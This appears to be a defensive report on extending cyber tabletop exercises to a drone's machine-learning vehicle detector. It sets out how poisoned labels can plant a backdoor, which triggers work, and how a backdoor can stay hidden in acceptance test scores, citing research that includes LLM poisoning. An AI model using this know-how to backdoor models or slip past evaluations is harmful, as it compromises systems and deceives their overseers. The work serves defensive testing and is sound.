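# Cyber tabletop exercises for AI-enabled weapon systems

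## What a cyber tabletop exercise is, and how machine learning is attacked

A cyber tabletop exercise is a wargame-like discussion, followed by analysis, that identifies cyberattacks on a system and ranks their risk to a mission. *Cyber Table Top Methodology in Test and Evaluation* (2021), a short description by the US Department of Defense, recommends it for weapons and for business and logistics systems. Nobody touches the system during the discussion. An operational team of users, maintainers, defenders and engineers carries out a mission on paper, and an opposing force team presents cyberattacks that could make the mission fail. The two teams argue over whether each attack would work and how much damage it would do, while a control team keeps order and later reports the results. The system may be a whole aircraft, one of its subsystems, or a group of systems that share a mission.

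The Department of Defense cautioned in its *Cyber Table Top Guidebook* (2018), the first edition of the official instructions, that a cyber tabletop exercise is not a typical wargame with moves and counter-moves. Its four steps are preparation, discussion, analysis and reporting. The department's 2026 documents use the name Department of War. MeriTalk's *DoD CIO Issues New IT Category Management Policy* describes this as a secondary title that followed a presidential executive order.

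### What the exercise is for

Security scanners and checklists find more possible weaknesses in a weapon than its program office can afford to investigate, and they don't show which ones could make a mission fail. In the talk *Using the Cyber Table Top Process to Perform a Cyber Risk Assessment*, Premore, a representative of the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, describes the exercise as a response to this problem. Participants enter each attack as a row in a spreadsheet, called the analysis table, and plot it on the risk matrix, a five-by-five grid of likelihood against mission impact. The program's leaders use the resulting ranking to decide where to spend money.

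The department's 2018 guidebook sorted the resulting recommendations into risks to test, risks to accept and risks to study further. In its examples, testers should check whether an attacker can get into System Y during pre-mission planning. The program can accept that data may leak through System Y, because no information essential to the mission is at risk there. Engineers should study the architecture further to see whether an intruder could move from System Y to Network Z. The current edition, the Department of War's *Cyber Table Top Guide* (2026), adds mitigation as a fourth option.

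The argument for holding a tabletop exercise early is cost. A vulnerability found late either forces an expensive redesign or remains in the weapon when it is fielded. In a conference briefing, the National Cyber Range (2016), a Defense Department facility that builds realistic networks for cyber tests and training, attributed late discoveries to programs' past practice of putting off defining their security requirements and waiting to verify their security controls until just before initial operational testing, in which users try the system under realistic conditions. A tabletop exercise can take place years earlier because participants need only a rough design to discuss.

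The department suggests a first exercise before Milestone A, the decision to start maturing the technology, to understand what security the system will need. Another before Milestone B, the decision to begin full engineering development, helps map where an attacker could get in. By Milestone C, the decision to start production, the exercise is for planning developmental testing, which is done during design and development to find and fix faults. Each exercise should build on the one before.

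The exercise produces a representative set of plausible attacks, which the department does not promise is complete. The department also asks participants to consider what an attacker could hit, rather than what analysts believe a particular enemy is targeting, because intelligence on enemy intentions is often thin. It overstates the results in both the 2018 and 2026 editions of the guidebook when it promises "demonstrated means of exploitation", since participants only discuss attacks and do not carry them out. Elsewhere in the 2018 edition, it more carefully calls testing the most effective way to prove or disprove an uncertain finding.

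### Origin and editions

Premore dates the method to 2014. The department's 2018 guidebook gives no year, but it says that the Naval Air Systems Command, which develops and supports the Navy's aircraft, devised the exercise with the National Cyber Range and the Test Resource Management Center, which runs the range. The range's staff described the method at a testing conference in March 2016, and the Navy command had published a handbook by that September, so 2014 is plausible, though the evidence for that specific year is Premore's statement.

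The March 2016 briefing already sorts threats into the three groups used later: those that testers must try out, those that need detailed analysis, and those that carry too little mission risk to test. Its example covers three Navy systems, the P-8A patrol aircraft, the Triton surveillance drone and a system called TacMobile. Triton had an initial cyber test at the range, which P-8A staff observed. A tabletop exercise on threats to the whole family of systems set requirements for follow-on tests of each.

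Emergency planners had long used tabletop exercises, but defense programs applied the idea to cybersecurity inconsistently until the Department of Defense began training people to run them (Ambroso, 2017). Ambroso's report, *Closing Gaps in Cybersecurity Developmental Test and Evaluation*, comes from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that works for the department. By November 2017, the institute and its partners had trained over 480 people that year, and more than 60 of them had qualified to run an exercise alone. Programs had held 16 exercises in the same months and planned at least 16 more. Ambroso does not report how many of the attacks proposed in the exercises worked when tested.

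The department issued its first guide on 2 July 2018 and a second edition, updated to match current practice, on 16 September 2021. It wrote the third edition, dated 14 October 2025, to fit a manual on cyber testing that came out in February 2026. Version 3.1 of the guide, issued on 5 March 2026, mostly corrected names and references.

The latest edition keeps the four steps, three teams and risk matrix of the first, but its treatment of the adversary is slightly looser. In 2018 the department described an exercise that focused more on technical risk and mission impact than on the threat, though programs could add threat analysis. Under the 2026 guidance, planners can either assume a highly capable adversary who knows the system well or use validated intelligence. The department has also added free software that calculates risk scores and generates the briefing. It is working on a shared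 library of past attacks, with any details that would identify the weapon removed, so that programs can reuse each other's work.

### What policy requires

The Department of Defense's Instruction 5000.89, *Test and Evaluation* (2020), requires program managers to conduct a mission-based cyber risk assessment, which identifies, estimates and ranks the risks that cyber events pose to a mission. Program managers are to use the assessment to identify the parts and interfaces that need specific attention in testing. The cyber tabletop is one type of mission-based cyber risk assessment, and the instruction mentions it only in brackets, as an example.

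The department set out what such an assessment must contain in Manual 5000.103, the Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), in force since 25 February 2026. The manual applies to all the department's systems, including prototypes and weapons in service that have undergone changes. At a minimum, the people doing the assessment need:

- details of the system, including which functions are critical to the mission
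- current threat intelligence
- a description of the attack surface, meaning the places where an attacker could reach the system
- a list and analysis of known vulnerabilities
- any earlier risk assessments and test results
- the incident response plan
- the missions and scenarios to examine

They must then trace possible attack paths through the design, assess the risk of each fault or exploit to the chosen mission, and hold a collaborative wargame with cyber attackers and defenders, operators and design engineers. Their report must include detailed attack scenarios, a ranking of potential vulnerabilities, and recommendations for remedies and testing. The department says the results should inform later tests without limiting them, so testers may still try attacks that ranked low.

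Because a wargame is required, an analyst working alone through a checklist no longer meets the minimum. A tabletop exercise is built around a wargame, and the Department of War states in the guide that it qualifies. It is still one of several methods. A presentation from NDIA (2021), a defense industry association, includes the Mission Risk Assessment Process for Cyber alongside it, though the presentation predates the manual by almost five years. The department argues that the tabletop is lightweight and costs less than the alternatives.

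The instruction at the top of this chain may soon change. GAO, the audit office of Congress, noted that as of March 2026 the department planned to revise its weapon testing policies by the end of the year. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* of DAU, the department's acquisition university, has entries up to April 2026 but lists no revision of the instruction since November 2020.

### How a model learns, and three ways to attack it

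Most software follows rules that programmers wrote. Developers of a machine-learning model instead write a procedure for learning from examples, and the model's behaviour comes from those examples. The department's guide uses a surveillance drone mission as an illustration. Engineers might equip that drone with a vehicle detector, a model that draws a box around each vehicle in the camera image.

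To build it, developers collect a large number of aerial images in which people have drawn boxes around the vehicles. The images and boxes together are the training data, and the boxes are the labels. The model starts as a long list of numbers, called parameters, that at first produce useless guesses. During training, a computer runs images through the model, measures how far its boxes are from the labels, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Then the developers freeze the parameters. The result is a trained model, which in practice is a file of numbers plus the code that runs them. No line in that file defines a truck, and an engineer cannot tell from reading the numbers how the model will treat a new image.

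Inference means running the trained model on new input. The drone's model takes in camera images and outputs boxes, and its parameters do not change.

Developers test the trained detector on labelled images that they kept out of training. This detector finds 90% of vehicles in clean test images, which are images no attacker has tampered with. Because it misses one vehicle in ten even without an attack, an operator who notices a miss cannot assume that an attack caused it. The 90% figure also doesn't account for false alarms, such as a shed that the detector marks as a truck. After the drone enters service, the program retrains the detector every quarter on imagery that a contractor has labelled.

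An attacker can interfere at several points in this cycle.

**Data poisoning** means changing the data a model learns from so that it later behaves as the attacker wants. It takes effect through training, which for the drone happens before the first flight and again every quarter. The attacker needs access to the imagery, the labels or the people who produce them, but not to the drone. The poisoning may affect everything the model does, or it may create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen.

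**Evasion** means changing a deployed model's input at inference so that it gives a wrong output, without altering the model. The attacker needs access to either the scene in front of the camera, for instance to put a patterned sheet over a truck, or the image on its way from the camera to the model.

**Model extraction** means obtaining a model's parameters or building a working copy from its outputs. It can happen any time after the model is trained. The attacker needs either the model file, perhaps from a contractor's server or a crashed drone, or a way to submit images and read the outputs. The drone's detector works as before, but the attacker can use the copy to practice evading it.

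Some of these attacks are already familiar in tabletop exercises. Breaking into the contractor's network to alter labels, or copying the parameter file from a maintenance laptop, is an ordinary intrusion. The glossary of the Department of Defense's 2018 guidebook defines a cyberattack as an attack via cyberspace, and its list of possible purposes includes corrupting data and stealing controlled information. Both intrusions fit that definition, but putting a sheet over the truck does not, because the attacker never accesses a computer.

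The current guide also emphasises flaws in networks and software. The Department of War wants the opposing force team to know the public catalogues of software vulnerabilities, weaknesses and attack patterns, and it wants the exercise to identify ports, misconfigurations, services and protocols from which testers can build test cases. A vendor can often patch a flaw listed in such a catalogue, but a detector that learned from doctored labels has no faulty line of code to patch. If the detector carries a backdoor, it may still find 90% of vehicles on clean test images. The department's 2026 manual tells planners to consider data poisoning and model extraction, but the exercise they would use was developed around intrusions into networks and software. Which of its steps apply to a component that learned its behaviour from data?

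## Adding the model and its data to the preparation

A machine-learning model affects the exercise from its first step, preparation. Before the teams meet, the program's engineers provide documents describing the system, which the opposing force team uses to plan its attacks. The team can also research the weapon, its developer and the supply chain on its own. But if nobody mentions that a contractor draws the bounding boxes that label the detector's training data, the team will probably spend its time on radios, ports and laptops, and the analysis table will include no attacks on the labels.

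### The drone mission and its detector

The Department of War (2026) builds the examples in its tabletop guide around an invented unit that flies surveillance drones. The unit has to watch a terrorist training camp for 24 hours and send live video to allied forces, because a leader they are looking for may visit. The camp is in the mountains at 10,000 feet, and the weather is clear. Two drones take turns over the camp for up to six hours at a time. Each flight lasts about seven hours from launch to recovery, and maintainers then have at most five hours to prepare the drone for its next flight. The video goes to a ground station and to portable terminals. The opposing force's mission is to stop the unit from capturing useful video of the leader.

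The vehicle detector is an invented addition to this mission. It runs on a computer aboard each drone and draws boxes around vehicles in the video before the video leaves the aircraft. As described earlier, it has a 90% detection rate and is retrained quarterly on contractor-labelled imagery. Operators cannot study 24 hours of video with equal care, so they use the boxes to notice when a vehicle is approaching the camp. If the detector misses the leader's car, the camera may be pointing elsewhere when the leader gets out. The guide's scenario also assumes that operators fully trust the system and its data links, so they may be slow to suspect a problem if the detector stops marking vehicles.

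### What the usual documents leave out

The opposing force works mainly from a system brief, a description of the attack surface, a criticality analysis and a threat assessment. Engineers write the brief for the exercise. The tabletop process has no steps for producing the other three, so planners have to develop or update them with the program's systems engineers. The Department of War's web page *Operational Resilience in Cyberspace* lists six recurring planning activities, including a risk assessment that draws on the results of the other five. If the engineers left the training data out of the attack surface description, the exercise will start with the same gap unless someone on the control team notices.

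The Department of War's minimum contents for the system brief include the system's functions, network diagrams, data flows, ports, protocols, software and hardware versions, maintenance, known vulnerabilities and protections. The heading "external data or services" might remind an engineer to mention the detector's labelling contractor, and "update frequency" might remind them to mention its quarterly retraining. But an engineer could fill in every heading truthfully without saying where the imagery comes from, who labels it, which existing model the developer started from, or who can submit images to the detector. For example, an engineer could correctly write "Quarterly update, loaded from a maintenance laptop" under maintenance. The opposing force would learn from this how the model file reaches the drone, but not how an attacker could change what the model has learned.

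The opposing force can question the engineers at technical meetings before the exercise. The department's list of common questions has the same emphasis as the brief: which operating systems are installed, which ports are open, how often someone patches the system, and whether it has USB ports. One question, about how components establish trust in each other, could lead to a useful discussion of whether the drone should trust a new model file, but someone would have to steer the discussion there.

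The attack surface description needs new rows. *Assessing DoD Mission Resilience* (Standard, 2025), a briefing by an official in the Defense Department's developmental testing office, shows a sample for an invented system that dispatches emergency vehicles. Each row lists an outside party, its route in, the first component it would reach, the direction of the data and the access controls on the way, then scores technical feasibility and threat out of five. The vehicles' internal data network gets a 4 for feasibility because it cannot authenticate or validate outside input, so any well-formed message gets in. The USB ports on the terminals get a 1 because they are disabled and filled with epoxy.

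This format would work for the detector's training, with the labelling contractor as the outside party, the label files as the route, and the training server as the first component. It fits the camera less well, because the outside party is anyone who can put an object in view, and the columns for access controls would be empty. The reasoning behind the vehicle network's score still applies well, since a camera cannot authenticate a scene and the detector will process any image it receives.

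The Department of War's 2026 manual advises planners to consider data poisoning and model extraction in a table of examples they should use when describing the attack surface. The same entry mentions "altered analytics and other attacks", which could include evasion but does not name it. The entry is very short, and the manual's advice on supply chains adds little to it. That advice is to establish where software, software libraries, firmware and hardware came from, and it does not mention datasets or pretrained models.

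In the criticality analysis, engineers identify the tasks the mission depends on and trace each one to the physical and logical assets that support it, directly or indirectly. On the drone, they would soon reach the camera, the onboard computer and the model file. They could easily miss the training images and labels, which aren't on the drone and aren't needed for that day's mission. But this quarter's labels affect what next quarter's detector will find. The test images belong in the analysis too, because the program relies on them for its 90% figure, and an attacker who could alter them might hide that a new version performs worse.

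Engineers might also decide that the detector is not critical, since operators can watch the video without it. That would be right only if operators watch all of the video and have not come to depend on the boxes, and engineers have to ask them to find out.

For the threat assessment, the Department of War advises planners to tell intelligence analysts about the system's technology, architecture and mission. The technology part covers hardware, software, manufacturer and version. An analyst given only these details about the drone might look into the maker of the onboard computer and never hear of the labelling contractor. The request should name the contractor and the sources of the imagery and the pretrained model. Planners could also ask whether the adversary has recovered a similar drone. They need to send the request early because intelligence agencies usually have to start a new task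 to answer it.

If they get little back, published research can serve as evidence of what an adversary could do. The sample intelligence assessment in Standard treats methods for reprogramming one type of chip as well understood, citing conferences and published papers. The same argument applies to attacks on image models, which researchers have publicly described in detail.

### Questions to add to the brief

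One extra page in the system brief would close most of these gaps. The questions in the table are unofficial suggestions, and the answers are invented for the example drone.

| Question | Answer for the example detector |
|---|---|
| Who uses the model's output, and for what? | Operators use the boxes to decide which parts of the video need close attention. |
| What did the developer start from? | A general-purpose image model from a public repository. |
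| Where does the training imagery come from? | Recordings of the unit's earlier flights. |
| Who labels it, and who checks the labels? | A contractor's staff label it on the contractor's own network. The program office checks a sample each quarter. |
| Where does training take place? | On a server at the drone's developer. |
| Who holds the test images? | The developer, on the same server as the training data. |
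| Who approves a new version? | The program office, if the new version still finds 90% of vehicles on clean test images. |
| Where are there copies of the model file? | On the drones, the maintenance laptops, the developer's server and the contractor's server. |
| Who can submit images and see the results? | Maintainers, the developer, and the contractor, whose staff use the current model to draft boxes and then correct them. |
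| What happens if the unit stops trusting the model? | Operators can turn off the boxes and watch the video unaided. The developer keeps earlier versions. |

These answers give the opposing force considerably more options. The labelling contractor holds both the labels and a working copy of the detector, so a single break-in there could let an attacker poison the data, steal the model and use the stolen copy to rehearse evasion. The developer keeps training data and test images on one server, so an intruder could alter both. The opposing force would have missed both problems if its brief had covered only the drone's ports and protocols.

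The answers also help the operational team. If someone proposes an attack on the labels, the team can point to the program office's sample check and argue about whether it would catch the change, which both teams would otherwise have to guess.

### When the training happens outside the boundary

Most of the places in the table are outside the drone's authorization boundary, the line around the components that a responsible official approves to operate as one system. The Department of War warns in the tabletop guide that exploring interfaces beyond this boundary, and beyond the program's control, "may not be feasible". In the drone example, the planners include the aircraft, the ground station, the portable terminal and the landing system. They leave out air traffic control and the radar aircraft, and they assume that satellite links and the NATO network are fully operational.

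Assumptions like these keep an exercise to a manageable size. The matching assumption for the detector would be that its labels are correct. But if the control team wrote that down, they would rule out an attack on the labels before anyone had discussed one.

Under the Department of Defense's rules for approving AI systems, the model can be inside the drone's boundary while its history is outside. The *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) divides an AI system into a model and an infrastructure layer, which is the hardware and software that host the model. Only the infrastructure layer needs an authorization to operate. A cybersecurity team assesses the model and adds the evidence to the infrastructure layer's file. Training environments fall under the same authorization policy, but the developer's server would have its own boundary, separate from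 the drone's.

According to the Department of Defense, adding a model to an approved system will typically not require a new authorization, although a change in risk should lead to one and the responsible official makes the final decision. The program might therefore install a new detector every quarter, each with its own assessment, without anyone reviewing the whole drone again.

The control team should ask for the evidence file, which could still be very useful to the exercise because it may be the closest thing the program has to a written history of the detector. The department wants the file to include the model's source, training background, scan results and cybersecurity test results. It may be thin, though, because the department presents the tailoring guide as guidance and best practice, lets its organisations meet the underlying requirements in their own way, and does not apply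 the guide retroactively to systems already in operation. The scans look for known software flaws, so they would miss a wrong label. The department also notes that vulnerabilities introduced through poisoned data may be hard to detect.

Programs can get access to what lies beyond the boundary if they arrange it in the contract. Under the Department of War's 2026 manual, the cyber working group, which plans a program's cyber testing, works with the contracting officer on several such provisions. The contract should give the government physical access to the contractor's facilities and to the development environments of the contractor and its suppliers. It should require the contractor to support attack surface analysis and mission-based cyber risk assessments, and to hand over data on how it protects its development tools and software pipelines. Where applicable, it should also provide for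 source code or the right to reverse-engineer the software. The list does not include training data, labels or model parameters, so the program would have to add them itself. Otherwise, if the control team first asks for them a month before the exercise, the contractor and its suppliers may have no obligation to provide them.

The manual also treats changes in the supply chain and the development environment as reasons to reassess a system's risk, so the department regards both as relevant to the weapon's security. The practical obstacle for a tabletop exercise is that the right people and documents may be unavailable.

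If they are, the control team can still include the attack by assuming the access. It could tell the opposing force that the attacker can change some of the labels in the next quarterly batch, without specifying how the attacker gained access. The guide's own drone example similarly allows for an insider at the drone's base camp and earlier access to the aircraft, the personnel or the ground station. Placing the insider at the labelling contractor requires no larger assumption. The teams could then discuss whether the sample check would find the altered labels and what the retrained detector would do over the camp.

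Such an assumption leaves out how hard it is to enter the contractor's network, which affects how likely the attack is. The Department of War expects that some interfaces left out of a first exercise will need further exercises, and labelling and training would be a good subject for one of these.

### Catalogues of attacks

Three of the public catalogues that the opposing force should know come from MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation. CVE lists known vulnerabilities in particular products, CWE lists the general kinds of weakness behind them, and CAPEC describes common patterns of attack. The guide also uses a fourth, ATT&CK, which classifies intruders' behaviour by tactic (the attacker's immediate goal) and technique (the way of reaching it).

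These catalogues are useful mainly for the computers around the detector. If the software that runs the model has a publicly known flaw, CVE should have an entry for it. CVE would not have an entry for a set of labels from which someone has removed every box around one type of truck, because the problem is in one program's data and not in a product that other people use.

ATT&CK also matters for the department's planned library of past attacks. One proposal is to keep the library in the Ontology for Attacks in Cyber Risk Assessments, which is still at an early stage of development. The Department of War notes that each attack in the ontology must have a tactic and a technique from version 11.3 of ATT&CK. Breaking into the contractor's network would fit easily, and altering the labels could probably be entered as data manipulation. Putting a patterned sheet over a truck involves no intrusion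 and has no obvious place. A team would have to leave that attack out or file it under a misleading tactic and technique, and the next program with an onboard detector might never learn of it. The department has not settled the library's final form, so it could still add a field for attacks on models.

MITRE's separate ATLAS catalogue (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) would suit this field because it covers tactics and techniques against AI-enabled systems. The Department of Defense describes it as a living knowledge base built on observed attacks and on realistic demonstrations by red teams, groups that attack a system to test it. The department drew on ATLAS for the threat tables in its tailoring guide, and arranged them by stage of the system's life.

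For the drone, the tables work well as prompts:

- **Acquisition.** An attacker could compromise the hardware, the data, the software or the model itself before the program receives it. The pretrained model from the public repository belongs here.
- **Development.** An attacker could add data to the training set, change existing images or labels, or tamper with the learning process. An attacker who obtains the training data could also use it to build a substitute model.
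- **Use.** The department lists 23 threats to deployed systems. They include evading the model, extracting it, training a proxy for it, and gaining access to its physical environment. The last of these gives the sheet over the truck somewhere to go.

The tables are less helpful on defences. All 23 threats in the last group share one paragraph of countermeasures, which lists configuration control, identification, encryption, contingency planning, scanning and monitoring. These would make it harder to steal the model file from a maintenance laptop, but would not stop someone on the ground from covering a truck.

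The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, AI 100-2. The 2025 edition classifies attacks by the stage of learning at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. These categories are useful for recording assumptions about the attacker. An attacker who has the detector's parameters can plan an evasion attack very differently from one who knows only that the drone carries a detector, so the analysis table should show which of the two the opposing force assumes.

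### What planners can find in official guidance

A planner who relied on the tabletop guide's reference pages would miss most of this material. The guide's glossary, acronym list and references have no entry for AI, machine learning or ATLAS. The references include the four older catalogues, but not the tailoring guide, which the department had issued more than seven months earlier. They also include the 2026 manual, which has a short entry on AI.

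The Department of Defense covers the testing of these systems separately in *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) and *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024). Both are more relevant to what happens after an exercise than to preparing for one.

The most relevant document may be Appendix M, on AI-enabled systems, to the department's guidebook on cyber developmental testing. Standard announced the appendix in July 2025, a month after the department published a new version of the guidebook. It was due online that August, but it is unclear whether it came out. The tabletop guide directs planners to Appendix L when a system has specialised parts such as control systems or embedded components. An onboard detector could arguably count as an embedded component, but AI is not among the guide's examples. A control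 team with a learned component to examine should ask the department's developmental testing office for Appendix M before settling its own list of questions.

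## Data poisoning as an exercise scenario

An attacker inside the labelling contractor's network could alter the labels used to train the drone's detector next quarter. To judge the threat to the mission, the teams need to know how altered labels can affect a model and roughly how many are needed to do so.

### How poisoned data changes a model

The computer that trains the detector cannot tell a wrong label from a right one, so the detector learns from both.

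**Indiscriminate poisoning** lowers a model's overall accuracy. In label flipping, a common technique, attackers change the labels on selected examples (Smith and Ingram, 2025, *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Sandia National Laboratories). An attacker could also delete boxes at random from the drone's training images, so that the detector learns to overlook vehicles of all kinds. The new version would probably fail the program office's 90% test, but the program would still lose a quarterly update.

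**Targeted poisoning** makes the model fail on particular inputs while it still works normally on others. For example, the attacker could delete the boxes around one type of pickup truck in the training images. In *AutoDetect*, a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) expect thorough testing to expose a detector that fails on an entire class of objects. But the drone program uses one performance figure for all vehicles, and failures on a rare type of truck would hardly change it.

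A **backdoor** makes the model fail only when a trigger is present. Smith and Ingram describe a 2017 experiment in which a model mistook a stop sign with a yellow square on it for a speed limit sign. According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), early researchers only had to stamp a small patch on a modest fraction of the training images and relabel them. These attacks usually succeeded, and the models stayed accurate on clean images.

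Training minimises a total error with two parts: the error on clean images, measured against the true labels, and the error on poisoned images, measured against the attacker's labels. To do well on both, the model has to use a feature that separates the two groups, and the trigger is one such feature. *DETOUR* (2026), a paper on backdoors in object detectors, gives a formal description with the same structure.

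Backdoors in detectors mostly cause either misclassification, such as marking a truck as a boat, or disappearance, in which the model draws no box around the object. Disappearance is more useful against the drone, because its detector marks only vehicles.

### How much poison an attacker needs

Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *CIS-BA*, tested an attack that closely matches what the labelling contractor could do. They assumed that the attacker could change labels but could not edit images, add new ones or control the training. They used an arrangement of ordinary objects, a person holding an umbrella overhead, as the trigger, and found it in 1,779 (1.5%) of the 118,287 everyday photographs in a standard training set. They then deleted the labels on the people under the umbrellas and trained detectors on the altered data, so that the detectors would miss them.

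They then filmed nine videos, totaling 17,100 frames, in varying light and from different angles and distances. The attacks succeeded over 97% of the time under these conditions, and over 95% of the time when the people and umbrellas moved in and out of the arrangement. Zhao and colleagues report that the attack works only if the attacker poisons more than 0.9% of the images.

These results may not hold for the drone. The camera in the videos was 1 to 17 metres from its subjects, whereas the Department of War has the drone filming from an altitude of 20,000 feet, at least 10,000 feet above the camp, so a trigger on a car would cover very few pixels. The attacker also needs a trigger that already appears in the training images, but these come from the unit's earlier flights, so an adversary could spend months driving suitably marked vehicles where the drones would film them.

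Liezenga and colleagues had much less success against a detector of military vehicles. They collected 1,456 images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks, pasted a small coloured patch into some of them, and relabelled the objects in those images as military trucks. With 20% of the training images poisoned, the patch caused the intended mistake at most 10% of the time. With 40% poisoned, the best result was 52%. But that detector's F1 score on clean images, which penalises both misses and false alarms, fell from 94 to about 72, a drop large enough that a program office would notice it.

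Even the 52% figure may overstate the backdoor's effect, because the detectors often misidentified objects as trucks in images without a patch, sometimes at least as often as in images with one. The wrong labels may simply have made them less accurate in general. Most of the images were taken from the ground, and Liezenga and colleagues call for larger and more realistic datasets before anyone draws firm conclusions.

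The difference between the two experiments looks smaller in absolute numbers. Zhao and colleagues poisoned 1,779 images, more than Liezenga and colleagues had in their whole dataset. The attacks also differed in design, so the number of poisoned images may not explain the different results. *BadDet+* (2026) found that some earlier attacks on detectors still failed after a substantial increase in the share of poisoned images, and concluded that poisoning data is not enough by itself. If that is true of the drone's detector, an attacker would also have to interfere with training on the developer's server.

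For language models, there is better evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment of this kind, run by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. Each document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish.

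With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The attack did not work with 100 documents. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. The number of poisoned examples still mattered most when they increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

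The figure of 250 poisoned documents doesn't transfer to the drone. Souly and colleagues tested no vision models, and their poisoned documents contained the exact output they wanted, while a missing box in an aerial image is a much weaker training signal. Their finding that adding clean data does not make the poison less effective might transfer. Zhao and colleagues used a single training set, so we cannot tell from their 0.9% threshold, about 1,065 images, whether a set twice as large would need twice as much poison. Until someone tests this on detectors, the opposing force should state its assumption as a number of altered images as well as a percentage, and the operational team should not assume that a bigger dataset is safer.

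### The attack in the analysis table

The Department of War's template lists access methods and effects on separate tabs, and assigns a mission impact only to effects. Each row's identifier combines the opposing force's mission, the attack and the variant. In the department's sample list, Mission 1 is to gain access and Mission 5 is to degrade sensors and subsystems, so the poisoning attack might be M1A1V1 on the access tab and M5A1V1 on the effects tab. The table below shows both rows as columns, without scores. The attack's trigger is a blue tarpaulin tied to a car's roof.

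| Column | Access: M1A1V1 | Effect: M5A1V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Change labels in the next quarterly batch | Keep the detector from marking the leader's car |
| Attack method | Log in to the contractor's network with a stolen password | Backdoor learned from missing labels |
| Attack description | The attacker deletes the boxes around vehicles with a blue tarpaulin on the roof and leaves the other labels alone. | The retrained detector overlooks vehicles with a blue tarpaulin. The leader's driver ties one on before the visit. |
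| Assumptions | The attacker can change labels but not images. Enough vehicles in the recordings have blue tarpaulins. The program office's sample check misses the change. | The missing labels are enough to create a backdoor. The trigger works from the drone's altitude. The new version passes its test. |
| When in the mission timeline | Up to several months before launch | When the leader reaches the camp |
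| Possible outcome or impact | The developer trains the detector on the altered labels. | The car gets no box. The detector marks other vehicles as usual. |
| Operational impact | Not applicable | Operators may be watching another part of the camp when the leader gets out. |
| Mitigations in place | Quarterly sample check of labels | Operators can watch the video without boxes. |

Other ways to achieve the same effect need their own access rows. An attacker on the developer's server could alter images as well as labels. The pretrained model might also have contained a backdoor before the developer downloaded it. Smith and Ingram warn that attackers exploit developers' trust in popular repositories.

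The assumptions are the most important part of these rows. The three in the effect column are technical claims about this detector, and experiments so far have settled none of them. If the opposing force leaves them out, the row will look as certain as one about an open port.

### Before, during and after the mission

The attacker changes the labels months before the example mission, which lasts about 25 hours, including the final recovery of data. The mission timeline column has room for only one moment, but this attack has at least three: when the attacker changes the labels, when maintainers load the new model onto the drones, and when the car arrives with its tarpaulin. The control team should record all three. Most of the chances to catch the attack come between the first two, when nobody on the operational team is flying.

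The usual stages of an intrusion also fit this scenario poorly. The department describes attackers who get in, move between computers, set up a channel for sending commands and then cause an effect. It wants the analysis to include realistic entry points and command channels so that testers can build test cases from them. The poisoning attack has an entry point at the contractor, but it needs no intruder on the drone and no command channel during the mission, since the driver triggers it with a tarpaulin. Cyber defenders watching the ground station and the portable terminals would find nothing, because nothing hostile is happening there. If the opposing force invents malware on the drone to supply the missing stages, the teams may recommend network monitoring, which would not stop this attack.

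The system brief lists how long the drone takes to restart and reload its software, and the teams discuss recovery times for each attack. Recovering from data poisoning is harder than the listed times suggest. A restart may clear a crashed program, but reloading the same model file restores the backdoor. Changing drones does not help either, since both carry the same version of the model.

Maintainers could load an older version of the detector in the five hours between flights if they had one at the base. But the developer keeps the earlier versions, and someone would have to know which of them came before the attack. The quickest remedy is for the operators to turn off the detector's boxes and watch the video unaided, but they would first have to suspect the detector.

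The next quarterly update may not remove the backdoor. If the developer trains each version on all the labels collected so far, the altered labels will still be in the training data. The backdoor may fade if the developer continues training the current model on new, clean data. Souly and colleagues saw this in language models, but the backdoors faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed in.

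The contractor's working method could also prolong the problem. Its staff correct boxes that the current detector has drafted, and a poisoned detector would draft no box around a car with a blue tarpaulin. Unless the staff noticed the missing box and added it by hand, they would leave the car unlabeled, as the attacker did.

### How a backdoor hides in the test score

Suppose the developer tests the new version on images containing 2,000 vehicles, and the trigger appears in 1% of the images, which contain 20 of the vehicles. The detector still finds 90% of the other 1,980, or 1,782. Of the 20 in images with the trigger, it finds 5%, which is one. In total it finds 1,783 out of 2,000:

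(0.99 × 90%) + (0.01 × 5%) = 89.15%

A detector that misses nearly all vehicles with the trigger scores 0.85 percentage points lower overall. Under a strict reading of the 90% rule, the program office would reject it. But if the true rate were still 90%, a random set of 2,000 vehicles would give a result at least that far from 90% about one time in five, so an official could easily attribute the drop to chance. If the test images contain no blue tarpaulins, the score stays at 90% and the new version passes.

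The attacker can do even better if the contractor also labels the test images. Deleting the boxes around the 20 vehicles stops them from counting as misses, so the detector scores 1,782 out of 1,980, which is exactly 90%.

Separate scores for different kinds of image would expose the problem, since one out of 20 is an obvious failure, but only if testers thought to sort the images by whether they show a tarpaulin. Testers should sort by vehicle type, time of day and terrain, but they cannot try every object an attacker might have chosen.

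They should also test the version of the model that runs on the aircraft. Developers often reduce the precision of a model's parameters so it can run on a small onboard computer. Smith and Ingram cite research in which this step itself activates a backdoor, including in object detectors. A test of the full-precision model on the developer's server would not detect the backdoor.

### Defences and their limits

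One defence is to search the training images for signs of tampering. Liezenga and colleagues trained a model to compress ordinary photographs and rebuild them. The model rebuilds unfamiliar patches badly, so a large error in one part of an image suggests that someone has pasted something there. To set a baseline, the researchers needed only 99 clean images of military and civilian vehicles, few enough for a person to check by hand.

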